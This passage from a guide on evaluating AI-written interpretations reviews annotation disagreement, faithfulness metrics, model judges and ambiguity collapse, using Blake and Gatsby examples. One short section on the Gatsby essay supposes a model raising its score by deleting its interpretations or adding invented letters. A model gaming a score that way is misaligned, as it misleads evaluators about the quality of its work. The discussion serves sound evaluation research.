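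Law has a similar source of legitimate disagreement. *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023) examines how annotators mark the facts that explain a court's decision. It calls this source *normative uncertainty*, meaning that more than one interpretation of the legal sources could justify the outcome, and distinguishes it from disagreement caused by missing context or unclear instructions.

### Letting annotators judge their own reasons

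Discussion takes time, and a confident colleague can sway the others. *VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a procedure that separates errors from *human label variation* without requiring annotators to agree. Annotators judged whether a statement follows from a short passage, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). The 500 items came from a collection on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

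1. Four annotators each chose one or more labels for every item and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label.
2. At least a month later, they saw all 1,933 reasons without names, including their own, and judged whether each one made sense for its label.
3. A label counted as an error if none of the reasons for it had the approval of the person who wrote it.

One item pairs a passage saying that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents per preprinted insert with the statement that inserts can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose "neutral" because the passage gives no maximum price, and everyone later approved their reasons. Another chose "contradiction" because the passage mentions cents and not $5, but rejected this reason on seeing it again. That label therefore counted as an error, although two other annotators still thought the reason made sense.

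By this test, 129 of the 878 labels were errors. Removing the labels and reasons that annotators rejected when reviewing their own work raised alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. Keeping only those that most of the other annotators approved raised it to 0.69. Deleting answers that other annotators reject will nearly always raise agreement among the rest, so the increase to 0.69 is less impressive than it looks. Much of the variation survived the annotators' review of their own work, after which items still had an average of 1.5 labels.

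The colleagues' approval also predicted which labels were errors better than the votes of 100 crowd workers did. The comparison favors the colleagues a little, since they had read the reasons and the team itself had identified the errors on reconsideration. Even so, it suggests that judgments from a few trained people who read one another's reasons may be more useful than many votes without reasons.

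Weber-Genzel and colleagues tried the procedure only on this task and acknowledge that they can't be sure it would work on others. For interpretation, the obvious danger is an annotator who keeps endorsing a bad reason. Suppose someone accepts the computer worm as a reading of Blake because "a computer worm also spreads unseen". If the annotator still finds this clever a month later, the label stays, because self-review catches only the errors that annotators recognize as errors.

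The results give some evidence that this happens. Of the three labels, "neutral" is the closest to an interpretation, since it applies where the passage doesn't settle the matter. Most of the colleagues rejected 118 of the reasons given for it, but the people who wrote those reasons stood by 92 of them. The colleagues may have been wrong, but self-review alone would have left those 92 unquestioned.

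If the majority decided, a panel of three Christians and one Jewish reader might reject Rashi's reading of the woman in Isaiah 7:14 as Isaiah's wife. It is better to ask colleagues to judge the reason given for a reading, not its conclusion. They can check whether the cited passage is in the text, whether it bears on the claim, and whether the stated frame accepts the link between them. A critic who thinks the worm in Blake's "The Sick Rose" is death can still confirm that "dark secret love" is evidence for secrecy.

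### Using models to supply the reasons

Writing and reviewing the reasons took each annotator about 41 hours, so *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) used models for both. Four models from the Llama and Qwen families wrote reasons for each possible label on the same 500 items, but could give none if a label was indefensible. They then scored their own reasons from 0 to 1.

Three of the four models found reasons for every label on every item, whereas the human annotators supported an average of 1.76 labels out of three. The models' scores were also poor at identifying the labels that the annotators had withdrawn. Their average precision, which measures how well a ranking puts the real errors near the top, was between 13.6% and 26.8%. A random order would reach 14.7%, and the human colleagues reached 46.5%.

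The models did better on a practical test. Zuo and colleagues trained small classifiers on the human labels and compared their predictions with the crowd workers' votes. Removing the labels that annotators had withdrawn lowered the F1 score of one classifier, BERT, from 0.584 to 0.550, while removing the labels that the models rejected raised it to between 0.586 and 0.642, depending on the model and the prompt. But in every case the predicted spread of votes moved further from the real one. This is a serious drawback for evaluating interpretations, which requires knowing how opinion divides as well as which answer is most popular.

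These models are old, and newer ones may be less likely to defend a bad label. Still, an evaluator shouldn't treat a reading as defensible just because a model can generate an argument for it. Model-written reasons are probably more useful as suggestions for human judges, who may not have thought of the best case for a reading they dislike.

### When models and people disagree about the same texts

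Models may be more helpful for finding the claims that need discussion. In their replication of the 14 political science studies, Nakamura and colleagues coded 100 texts from each without training or discussion. Thirteen language models applied the same written rules (the *codebook*), and 165 crowd workers coded a smaller set.

In the seven studies where the three researchers agreed best, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest, Mistral 7B, agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven, the researchers' average alpha was 0.28, and the same models agreed with them at between 0.29 and 0.44. The models also had more trouble with texts that divided the researchers. In the seven studies with better agreement, the models matched one researcher's label about 89% of the time when the other two agreed with each other, and 66% when those two disagreed. Crowd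 workers also split more often on the texts that divided the researchers, but they agreed with the researchers less than recent models did.

The researchers then wrote a codebook for the question of whether a text discusses an adversary's domestic politics, with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Their agreement with one another rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also agreed with them more. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B did worse, perhaps because the new instructions were longer. The overall improvement is good evidence that vague instructions had caused much of the disagreement in that study, but the researchers tested a new codebook on only one of the 14.

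Nakamura and colleagues infer that people and models disagree because the texts or the rules are ambiguous. That is plausible when a category is loosely defined, but a text can also be hard without being ambiguous. A dense paragraph may have one correct label that tired people and weak models both miss. Karjus points out that models from different companies can make the same errors, so agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it appears. If every model has learned the false citation of Rashi from the same websites, they will all accept it.

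An evaluator can first send human judges the claims on which several models disagree, but should add a random sample of the claims on which the models agree, because models can agree on a mistaken reading. Judges can also agree merely because the codebook tells them what to conclude. A rule that the worm in Blake's poem always means death would produce perfect agreement, but it would be a bad rule because it decides the interpretation for them. A codebook should define terms such as "supported" and "possible" and leave the meaning of the poem to the judges.

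### What to do with a split vote

Judges should vote separately on each claim and write down a reason before discussing it. The University of Stuttgart's *From Disagreement to Data* describes an annotation tool that follows this order. Annotators work in pairs. They label texts independently, discuss their disagreements in a chat window and may then revise their labels. Cases they can't resolve go to experts, who can change the guidelines. The tool keeps every label, message and revision, so anyone can later see whether a label changed because of an argument or a new rule.

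For interpretations, the evaluator can take each split through four steps:

1. *Recheck the facts.* Confirm the wording, the edition and any source that a judge relied on.
2. *Clarify the guideline.* Make sure that the judges understood the claim and the labels in the same way.
3. *Identify the interpretive frame.* Ask each judge which tradition, theory or legal method the answer assumes.
4. *Keep what remains as variation.* Record each answer with its reason and the number of judges who chose it.

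Suppose five judges vote three to two for the claim "Blake blames the worm, not the rose." One judge who rejected it quoted "her secret love" from Blake's notebook version, and changes sides after checking the published poem. The evaluator then learns that another judge accepted the claim only because the worm does the damage, which nobody disputes. So the evaluator rewrites the claim as "The poem treats the rose as innocent" and asks everyone to vote again.

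This time two judges accept it and three reject it. One of the three relies on what Blake wrote about hidden desire in other works, though the evaluator asked for a reading of this poem alone, so the evaluator records that vote separately, under its own frame. The other four split evenly over the opening line, because "O Rose, thou art sick!" can express pity or an accusation. Both sides can cite the poem's words, so the evaluator keeps both answers. A scoring sheet that let judges choose more than one answer would have made this easier to see.

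A split that survives the first three steps may still not be legitimate, because a habit, such as accepting whatever repeats the text's own words, can also produce a consistent minority vote. If a judge can't give any reason that the frame accepts, the evaluator should mark the claim "unresolved" and perhaps ask another expert. Jayaweera and Dorr likewise consider ambiguity in the language itself the most reliable sign that people have really interpreted a text differently.

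Claims that remain open affect any overall score. Nakamura and colleagues advise calculating a range, counting every open case first as a "no" and then as a "yes", rather than forcing these claims into a category. The share of acceptable claims lies between *a*/*N* and (*a* + *u*)/*N*, where *N* is the number of claims, *a* the number clearly accepted and *u* the number still open. For the two raters in the table, the range is initially 80% to 95%. If the four steps lead them to accept four of their 15 disputed claims and reject six, five remain open and the range narrows to 84% to 89%.

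## Automatic metrics and model judges

Human judgments are slow to collect, so an evaluator with thousands of claims will want software to do some of the judging. Researchers use language models as judges, along with programs called *metrics* that score how well a source supports a text. They designed most metrics for summaries and factual answers, where any unsupported claim counts against the text. These metrics are therefore useful for checking plot and attribution but risky for judging interpretation.

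### Three kinds of faithfulness metric

*Entailment metrics* use a classifier, a model trained to estimate whether one sentence follows from another. SummaC, a typical example, works in three steps:

1. Split the source and the output into sentences.
2. For every pair, estimate how likely it is that the source sentence entails the output sentence.
3. Combine the estimates. In the simplest version, each output sentence keeps its best score, and the metric averages those.

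Given Blake's "The Sick Rose", a good classifier should score the paraphrase high. It should score both the secrecy reading and the invented letter low, because no line entails either. Novels are also difficult because the evidence for a claim can be spread over many chapters. For example, no single sentence in *Great Expectations* entails the claim that Pip treats Joe, the blacksmith who raised him, worse as he gets richer.

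*A Comparative Analysis of Faithfulness Metrics and Humans in Citation Evaluation* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) compared seven metrics with human judgments of 12,681 statements and the web pages cited for them. People had marked each page as giving full, partial or no support. Most of the metrics could process no more than 512 words at a time, so the researchers split the pages into pieces of up to 150 words. Anyone using such a metric on a novel would also have to split the text.

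The best metrics separated full support from no support fairly well but had trouble with partial support. In one example, the claim was that Macquarie Island is the most humid place in Australia and lies off the coast of Tasmania. The page supported only the first part, and three metrics gave inconsistent scores. These metrics are now old, but partial support still matters because it is common in criticism. "Blake calls the worm's love 'secret', so hiding is what makes it harmful" starts with a correct quotation and ends with an inference. A reader couldn't tell from a middling score which half lacked support.

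Zhang and colleagues also tested metrics that measure similarity instead of entailment, such as BERTScore, which matches each word in one text with the closest word in the other. BERTScore was better than the best entailment metrics at picking out supporting text from a pool of mostly irrelevant documents. Like the character-matching score for quotations, it is better for finding a passage than for deciding whether to accept it.

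*Question-answering metrics* compare answers instead of sentences. FEQA, which Durmus, He and Diab published in 2020, is an early example. The usual procedure is this:

1. Turn parts of the output into questions that the output answers.
2. Have a model answer the same questions from the source.
3. Compare each pair of answers, often by counting shared words.
4. Average the results.

Suppose the question is "What destroys the rose?" The answer from the output is "the worm" and the answer from the poem is "the invisible worm". If "the" is ignored, the output's only word appears in the poem's answer, so precision is 1, but only one of the poem's two words appears in the output's answer, so recall is 0.5. The F1 score is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5), or 0.67, even though both answers are right.

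This kind of metric suits questions about who did what. One STORYSUMM summary attributed a husband's insult to the wrong man, so "Who called her a Karen?" would get different answers from the summary and the story. The metric works much less well for "What does the worm stand for?", because the poem doesn't answer that question. A careful model will decline to answer, while a careless one might return "dark secret love", which has no word in common with "secrecy".

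Irony can cause the opposite error. If a model takes the first sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* at face value, the metric might generate a question about what a rich single man wants. The answer is "a wife" in both the output and the novel, so the misreading passes.

*Claim-by-claim metrics*, such as FActScore, split the output into claims, find passages relevant to each one, and use a model to judge whether the passages support it. The score is the fraction of claims that are supported. Suppose one answer about "The Sick Rose" contains the paraphrase, the secrecy reading and the broader sexual reading, while another contains the paraphrase, the invented third stanza with the gardener, and the invented letter. A strict checker finds only the paraphrase supported in each, so the defensible answer and the largely invented one both score 33%. Either would score 100% if it contained only the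 paraphrase.

The evaluator can avoid this by setting the interpretive claims aside before calculating the score. The first answer then gets one out of one and the second still gets one out of three. The evaluator still has to grade the two readings on the evidence for them, though the metric can help by checking the quotations they rely on. A person should check the sorting, because a model that mistakes the letter for an interpretation would remove it from the score.

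### The Ambiguity Rewrite Metric

Some claims divide readers even when they all have the same text. *Is the Top Still Spinning?* (Subbiah, Kim and colleagues, 2025) discusses a story that seems to describe an alien abduction but mentions only strange figures. A model's summary calls them aliens. Many readers find that reasonable, while others point out, correctly, that the story never says so.

Instead of asking for a verdict, the researchers had a language model rewrite the claim. The model's instructions were to fix anything ambiguous or unfaithful and to repeat the claim unchanged if it found no problem. In the alien example, the rewrite returns to the story's own description. If *s* is the original claim, *r* the rewrite, *E* the explanation and *M* the model, then *M*(*s*) = (*r*, *E*), which gives three measurements:

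- whether *r* is the same as *s*;
- how many words the model added, removed or replaced to get from *s* to *r*;
- how many separate points *E* contains.

Changing "Aliens took him" to "Strange figures took him", for example, replaces one word and adds another, so the distance is two. More edits are meant to show that the original claim was further from a plain account of the story. The Ambiguity Rewrite Metric (ARM) that Subbiah and colleagues tested uses only the first measurement, and counts a claim as subjective if the model rewrote it at all. That may be better, because the number of edits is a poor guide to their importance. Changing "The worm is death" to "The worm may be death" also takes two edits, but it makes a definite claim tentative.

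The researchers used the STORYSUMM summaries, which contain 568 sentences. They first asked whether ambiguous claims are peculiar to language models. Three graduate students wrote 15 summaries of the same stories, and three hired annotators judged whether each claim was faithful. All three annotators agreed on 76% of the human-written claims and 73% of the model-written ones. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.23), so people seem to write ambiguous claims about as often as models do when summarising stories.

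A separate study tested the rewrites, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced. Annotators saw either the original claim or its rewrite in the summary and judged whether it was faithful. They then saw the other version and chose the better of the two.

| Result | Original claims | Rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| All three annotators agree | 36% | 57% |
| At least two call the claim faithful | 20% | 89% |
| Annotators prefer this version | 23% | 77% |

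Agreement rose by 21 percentage points. It started low because this study used only claims the model had chosen to rewrite. The published percentages are consistent with a sample of just 91 claims, 44 in their original form and 47 as rewrites, and with so few claims the size of the gain is uncertain.

ARM was less effective at finding the subjective claims. Two of the researchers had labelled every claim in the collection. Measured against their labels, ARM's balanced accuracy was 69%, compared with 66% for Claude when given a few examples and asked whether a claim was objective. ARM's F1 score, averaged over the two labels, was lower than Claude's, at 0.53 against 0.62. This suggests ARM rewrote many claims the researchers considered objective.

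A more basic objection is that ARM rewards restatement, because claims that repeat the story's words pass and claims that explain them are likely to be rewritten. Three people will readily agree that strange figures took someone if the story says so. But a reader who finishes the story without suspecting aliens has probably missed something, and the rewritten summary no longer helps them. Applied to Blake, the same instruction could turn "The worm stands for secrecy" into "The worm has a 'dark secret love'", which nobody would dispute but which explains nothing.

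Subbiah and colleagues have a partial answer, since they meant ARM for summaries and left general commentary out of the scoring. A remark that a story is about love overcoming obstacles gets no faithfulness label. They also sorted the ambiguous claims into four types, and the alien type was the rarest:

- *Wording*: the summary uses a word that only partly matches the story's.
- *Detail*: it assumes something minor that the story doesn't state.
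- *Causation*: it skips a step that explains why something happened.
- *Explicit*: it states outright what the story only implies or deliberately leaves open.

Wording was the most common type. Replacing a vague or misleading word is usually an improvement, so the objection applies mainly to the "explicit" claims, which also matter most in literary commentary.

One could adapt the method by having the model keep an inference but state how certain it is. For example, "The strange figures seem to be aliens" keeps the reading while making clear that the story doesn't confirm it. The metric would then detect *ambiguity collapse* without penalising a cautious interpretation, though someone would have to test whether annotators still agree more about the new version. The evaluator should also read the explanations, because ARM labels both the invented letter and an overconfident reading "rewritten".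 Only the explanations can show that the letter should be deleted and the reading qualified.

### Validating a judge when several answers are defensible

A *model judge* is more flexible than a metric because the evaluator can describe the task in ordinary language, but its ratings can be erratic. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* found that judges' scores change when the same model rates the same response again, and that they bunch near the top of the scale. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, measured the inconsistency between repeated ratings on several tasks. So a single score of 9 out of 10 for a reading of Blake means little until the evaluator has repeated the question and had the same judge rate a bad reading.

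Before relying on a model judge, evaluators usually collect several human ratings of each item, reduce them to one "correct" label, often by majority vote, and measure how often the judge agrees with it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows why this goes wrong when an item has more than one reasonable rating. Raters are usually given a *forced choice*, in which they must pick one answer, but they can instead be asked for a *response set*, meaning every answer they consider reasonable.

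Suppose raters must decide whether "Aliens took him" is faithful to the story. Of the raters, 40% would accept only "faithful", 20% would accept only "unfaithful", and 40% think both answers are reasonable. Forced choice makes the last group pick one answer, so the result depends on how they choose.

| Answers the rater finds reasonable | Share of raters | "Faithful" votes if a tenth of the last group pick it | "Faithful" votes if nine tenths pick it |
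|---|---|---|---|
| Only "faithful" | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Only "unfaithful" | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 40% | 4% | 36% |
| Total | 100% | 44% | 76% |

The majority label changes from "unfaithful" to "faithful" although nobody's opinion of the claim has changed. With response sets, 80% of raters endorse "faithful" and 60% endorse "unfaithful" in both cases.

The first version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, expresses this as a decomposition of the ratings:

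*O* = *F*(*E*θ*)

Here θ* is the share of raters who would settle on each response set if they worked carefully. *E* describes their mistakes, such as overlooking a reasonable answer. *F* describes how they choose when forced to give only one answer, and *O* is the distribution of votes that the evaluator sees. In the example, if nobody makes a mistake and a fraction *p* of the last group picks "faithful", the share of "faithful" votes is 0.4 + 0.4*p*.

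Mistakes can also change the majority. Suppose a quarter of the people who would accept both answers don't notice the case for "unfaithful". They join the "faithful" group, which grows to 50%, while the group accepting both shrinks to 30%. Even if only a tenth of the smaller group picks "faithful", the total is 53% instead of 44%.

The evaluator can't infer the raters' opinions from their votes. A result of 76% "faithful" could come from the raters in the table, who think the claim is open, or from a group divided over which single answer is right, in which 76% accept only "faithful" and 24% accept only "unfaithful". Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even if raters make no mistakes, forced choice reveals the response sets only when every possible set has its own option. For a yes-or-no question, that means adding a third option for "both are reasonable".

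This affects which judge an evaluator chooses. In a hypothetical set of 100 claims, 50 have one right answer and 50 are open. Human raters habitually mark the open ones "unfaithful". Judge A gets 48 of the settled claims right and marks all the open ones "faithful". Judge B gets only 35 of the settled claims right but, like the raters, habitually marks the open ones "unfaithful".

| | Judge A | Judge B |
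|---|---|---|
| Settled claims right | 48 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Matches the majority label on all claims | 48% | 85% |
| Gives a reasonable answer on all claims | 98% | 85% |

The conventional test picks Judge B, even though it makes 15 real mistakes and Judge A makes only two. In experiments on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that the judge chosen by the conventional method performed up to 31% worse than the one chosen with response sets. The usual gap may be much smaller.

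The first version's simulations are also useful for deciding how to spend a limited budget. Collecting three human ratings per item instead of one helped more than any other change tested. But if the question included an option for every response set, one rating per item was as good as three. Which judge came out best mostly depended less on human mistakes than on how people and models resolved open items.

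Response sets for literary claims need limits. A rater who answers "both" on whether Blake wrote the letter has misunderstood the question. A lazy rater could tick every box, so anyone who chooses "both" should give a reason for each answer. If many claims are open, a judge can score well by luck because nearly any answer to an open claim is acceptable, so the evaluator should report the judge's results on settled claims separately, as in the table for Judges A and B.

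### Playing the poet

In *Poller*, Wang, Wong and colleagues (2026) tried to improve model judges by having them take the author's point of view. Five professional Chinese poets supplied 40 unpublished modern poems, eight each. GPT-4 Turbo interpreted every poem under eight headings, such as content, imagery, rhythm, and thought and emotion. The poets then scored the interpretations of their own poems from 0 to 100, and the average score was 79.08.

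Four models scored the same readings under the same rules, and all gave higher average scores than the poets did under every heading. GPT-4 Turbo gave the highest, at 93.46 overall. Wang and colleagues suspect that it favours its own writing. That could be part of the reason, but DeepSeek-R1 also scored GPT-4's readings highly, at 91.69.

In the Poller method, the model judge is prompted to play the poet, using the poet's background and views on poetry, along with critics' comments on the poet's other work. The researchers tried several versions of the prompt, and the best one also made the judge state its role before scoring. The table shows the gap between the models' average scores and the poets'.

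| Judge | Plain prompt | Poet's background | Background and stated role | The same, plus "you wrote this poem" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 14.38 | 10.52 | 6.13 | 8.72 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.61 | 9.52 | 6.69 | 10.81 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.01 | 11.88 | 6.40 | 9.27 |
| Qwen2.5 Turbo | 8.58 | 13.59 | 6.60 | 7.55 |

The best version brought every judge closer to the poets, but it isn't clear that taking the poet's standpoint was the reason. Background information alone made two of the four judges worse. All four did worse when told they had written the poem than when given only the role, although telling them this should have strengthened the effect.

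The measure is also weak because it compares averages, not scores for individual poems. If a poet gave two readings 60 and 100 and the judge gave them 100 and 60, the gap would be zero. A judge that gave every reading 79 without reading any of them would have an average gap of about 1.1, far smaller than any of the models'. Poller may therefore have only made generous judges stricter, and scores for each poem would show whether it also made them better at telling a good reading from a bad one.

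The experiment suits an evaluator who has adopted Hirsch's standard, but the method would be harder to use with a dead author. A model playing Blake could claim that he had venereal disease in mind, but that would be no better evidence than the invented letter. An evaluator who tries the method on older texts should require the judge to cite the author's real writings for anything it claims the author intended.

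### Does the judge use the text?

A model judge can produce steady, plausible scores that depend little on the text it is judging. An experiment by Wang and Zhou (2026), in *SAGE*, is relevant here, although their system rates the literary quality of stories, not interpretations of them. They used 50 canonical short stories, 30 stories from commercial magazines, and 20 stories written by language models. GPT-5-mini scored each story from 1 to 5 for its treatment of culture, emotion and philosophical questions.

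The model did this twice, once with only the text and once with only the title and author. In an earlier paper on SAGE, Wang and Zhou explain that the text-only prompt had instructions to ignore prior knowledge and cite passages, while the title-only prompt had instructions to draw on published criticism. They expected the two sets of scores to differ greatly if the scores depended on remembered opinions.

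The average scores differed by at most 0.05 points overall and 0.09 within each group of stories. Wang and Zhou take this as evidence that the method is robust. They argue that reputation can't explain the match, because the titles of the model-written stories carry no literary information.

That last result suggests the opposite. If the titles carried no information, the model had nothing to judge, yet its average score for those stories was almost the same as when it could read them. It may have guessed that unknown stories were mediocre, or something in the titles may have given them away. The model can still draw on memory when a canonical story's title is removed, since it can easily recognise a famous story from its opening. The close match is therefore compatible with a judge that hardly uses the text. Averages could also hide large differences between individual stories.

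The other signs of reliability have similar limits. The 94% agreement was between two model evaluators, so it doesn't show that models agree with critics. The model revised its assessment over five rounds, and 98.8% of the scores hardly changed between the fourth and fifth. But in the fourth round it could change only its confidence, so the scores had probably settled by then. When Wang and Zhou compared pairs of stories with established reputations, SAGE agreed with the scholars on 13 of the 15 pairs. That is encouraging, but a model could do as well by remembering the reputations.

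Anyone using a model to judge readings can test it more directly by planting errors. The evaluator copies some sound readings of "The Sick Rose" and adds one fault to each copy, such as "lust" for "love", a reference to an invented letter, or "certainly" for "perhaps". A judge that uses the text should mark down the altered line, and one that checks sources should mark down the invented letter. A planted invention would also have revealed the problem with Qwen3 14B, the LALA judge that gave full marks to the vinyl-record answer, before anyone relied on its scores.

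## Reporting the result

In an invented example, a model writes an essay on F. Scott Fitzgerald's *The Great Gatsby* (1925), in which the rich Jay Gatsby tries to win back Daisy Buchanan, whom he loved before she married. Evaluators split the essay into 40 claims and judge each one.

| Kind of claim | Number | Sound | Faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations | 6 | 5 | 1 not in the novel |
| Facts about the text | 12 | 11 | 1 wrong |
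| Outside facts | 4 | 3 | 1 invented |
| Interpretations | 18 | 14 supported | 3 weak, 1 contradicted |

The wrong fact is that the novel's green light is at the end of Gatsby's dock, when it is at the end of Daisy's. The invented fact is a letter in which Fitzgerald explains the light. The contradicted interpretation is that Nick, the narrator, thinks Gatsby is no better than Daisy's friends. In the novel, Nick tells Gatsby, "You're worth the whole damn bunch put together."

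### Why one score misleads

A strict checker passes only what the novel entails, here five quotations and 11 facts. The essay scores 16 out of 40, or 40%, because the checker fails the three true outside facts and the 14 supported interpretations along with the inventions.

A lenient judge who rejects only claims that contradict the novel would reject the misplaced light and the reading of Nick, so the same essay scores 38 out of 40, or 95%. The false quotation passes because it fits the plot, and Fitzgerald's letter passes because nothing in the novel rules it out.

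A model could raise either score by making the essay worse. If it deleted every interpretation, the strict score would rise to 16 out of 22, or 73%, but the essay would no longer explain anything. If it added ten more invented letters, the lenient score would rise to 48 out of 50, or 96%.

Scoring checkable claims and interpretations separately, without averaging the two scores, avoids both problems. The essay has 3 faults in 22 checkable claims, and 14 of its 18 interpretations have support. Ten more invented letters would raise the faults to 13 in 32, and deleting the interpretations would leave the second score empty.

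The counts still give every fault equal weight. Putting the light on the wrong dock may be a slip, while the letter could be the main evidence for several interpretations. The evaluator should list the faults, say which interpretations depend on them, and regrade those interpretations without the false evidence.

### What to state with the scores

Readers can't use the scores without knowing how the evaluator reached them. For the *Gatsby* essay, the report could include these entries:

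| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Edition | the first edition, 1925 |
| Interpretive frame | close reading, with American history of the period as background |
| Judges | three teachers of American literature, who voted separately before discussing |
| Labels | "supported" covers readings graded "well supported" or "possible" |
| Remaining disagreement | two of the 14 supported readings passed by two votes to one |

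The edition matters even for a modern novel. Near the end of *The Great Gatsby*, Nick calls the green light "the orgastic future" in the first edition, but "the orgiastic future" in some later ones.

The last entry changes the result. If the judges can't settle the two split votes, between 12 and 14 of the 18 interpretations are supported, or 67% to 78%, and reporting only 78% would hide that range.

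### Ambiguity collapse

An essay could have no faults in either score and still mislead readers by presenting one meaning of the green light as the only one. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) introduced the term "ambiguity collapse" for this in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*. They object that the model's choice bypasses the discussion through which people would normally settle or dispute a meaning.

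Asked about the green light in *The Great Gatsby*, a Khan Academy tutoring chatbot answered as Gatsby that it "represents my yearning for the past and my hope to reunite with ...". This reading is well supported, since the light burns on Daisy's dock and Nick first sees Gatsby stretching out his arms towards it. But on the last page Nick also connects the light with the Dutch sailors who first saw Long Island, and with a future that everyone keeps chasing. The chatbot's answer would still get full marks for support, because a support score measures only the claims an answer makes, not what it leaves out.

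The example is weaker than Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest, because the chatbot was playing Gatsby. Gatsby can reasonably say what the light means to him, and he can't know what Nick will make of it after Gatsby's death. The same reading would be a clearer case of ambiguity collapse if an essay presented it as the light's whole meaning in the novel.

Teachers and critics also sometimes insist on one meaning. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think models are more worrying because so many people consult them, users tend to take a polished reply as final, and there is usually no procedure for challenging it. This is plausible, but the paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often readers of a polished reply stop looking for other meanings.

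### When one reading is enough

Gur-Arieh and colleagues don't object to every choice of meaning. They exclude words with one clearly correct sense in context, and accept that a model often has to choose in order to be useful. For the texts that literary critics, believers and lawyers interpret, one reading is usually enough in these cases:

- The question specifies a viewpoint, such as "What does the light mean to Gatsby?" or "How does Rashi explain this verse?"
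- The user asks for the best case for a particular reading.
- A court with authority over the question has settled it.
- The evaluator has looked for rival readings and found only weak ones.

In other cases, the evaluator can score whether the answer offers alternatives, but shouldn't reward a long list of poor ones. The College Board's *AP English Literature and Composition 2025 Scoring Guidelines* (2025), which examiners use to mark essays by American high-school students, has a useful rule for this. An essay can earn a point by accounting for other interpretations, but a phrase such as "While another reader may see …" isn't enough, because the alternative has to be part of the argument.

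Students can also earn that point in other ways, including a vivid style, so it doesn't measure alternatives alone. An evaluator could use a separate mark:

| Mark | What the answer does |
|---|---|
| 0 | presents one meaning as settled |
| 1 | admits that there are other readings but develops none |
| 2 | gives evidence for at least one rival and explains where the readings part |
| Not scored | gives one reading where one is enough |

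An answer could score 2 by comparing the reading of the light as Gatsby's hope of winning Daisy with the wider reading of it as a future that nobody reaches. The readings differ once Gatsby has Daisy next to him and Nick remarks that the light is "again a green light on a dock". If it stands only for winning Daisy, it has lost its significance by then, but on the wider reading it still matters on the last page.

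A rival interpretation should earn marks only if it would rate at least "possible" by itself, and further rivals shouldn't add marks. Weak rivals still count toward the total number of interpretations, so adding five, such as "envy, because envy is green", would lower the essay's support score from 14 out of 18 to 14 out of 23, or 61%. The scale would need a trial to see whether judges apply it consistently.

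Ambiguity collapse can also affect the scoring. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that a model judge has to choose a meaning for vague terms in its instructions, and even detailed definitions leave borderline cases. They describe a content-moderation process in which a model applies several paraphrases of the same policy, and people review the cases where its verdicts differ. An evaluator could do the same with the definitions of "supported" and "weak".

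### How AI readings affect readers

The qualities that earn an answer marks may not all help readers. Zhi, Long and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?* with 400 American adults recruited online. Each person interpreted three poems: Linda Pastan's "Love Poem", Marilyn Nelson's "Dusting" and Langston Hughes's "Theme for English B".

The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone, with one AI reading on the screen, or with three. GPT-4o had written the readings beforehand. For each poem, participants picked out a distinctive word or phrase, a line that revealed the poet's voice, and an element of style, then explained the effect of each. Two graders with English degrees marked the answers. Participants also rated their enjoyment of each poem and their confidence in interpreting it.

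| | No AI | One AI reading | Three AI readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 141 | 115 | 144 |
| Interpretation quality (1–5) | 1.65 | 2.52 | 2.25 |
| Writing quality (1–5) | 1.68 | 2.71 | 2.46 |
| Enjoyment (1–7) | 5.5 | 5.9 | 5.4 |
| Confidence (1–7) | 5.6 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Both kinds of help improved the quality of people's interpretations and writing. Only the single reading increased their enjoyment and confidence, and the increase was modest and limited to people who had never taken a college humanities course. More experienced readers did not enjoy the poems more with AI help, and those given three readings were less confident than those who worked alone.

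Some of the better marks came from copying. In the group with one reading, 15.4% of the answers were identical to the AI's. But answers that overlapped little with the AI's still averaged 2.30 for interpretation, against 1.65 for people working alone, so copying is unlikely to explain the whole gain. Participants didn't take another test without the AI, so the results don't show that anyone became a better reader.

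Participants who said they had used the AI got higher marks than those who said they hadn't, but enjoyed the poems less. With one reading, average enjoyment was 5.67 for the first group and 6.11 for the second. Zhi and colleagues suggest that heavy reliance on the AI deprives readers of the pleasure of discovery. Alternatively, people who weren't enjoying a poem may have been more inclined to rely on the AI. The participants chose how much to use it, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

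Zhi and colleagues' conclusion that "less is more" is weaker evidence against offering alternatives than it seems. Their experiment tested the effect of more AI commentary, not the effect of learning that a symbol is open to dispute, because the three readings picked out different features of a poem and were not chosen to disagree about its meaning. People also had to click to see the second and third readings, and in 42.1% of cases they looked at neither.

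The result supports keeping alternatives short. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest a control that lets users switch between a best guess and other readings, and Zhi and colleagues suggest holding back the AI's help until readers have spent some time with the poem. To find out whether a design helps readers, an evaluator has to test the readers, because a high score for the AI's answer is not evidence that the design helps them.

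### Passing checks and establishing an interpretation

High scores can also lead people to accept an interpretation too readily. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (Jing, 2026) describes a historical report in which every citation is genuine and every cited page exists. The report passes checks on its facts, sources, coverage and logic. But its main causal judgment repeats another historian's without addressing the counterevidence in the original documents or explaining why that historian's generalisation applies to the case.

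For example, the report might explain why a strike collapsed by accurately citing a historian who blamed a lack of leaders, even though the union's archive contains letters from leaders who were organising the strike until its last day. The citation shows that the historian held this view but doesn't address the letters.

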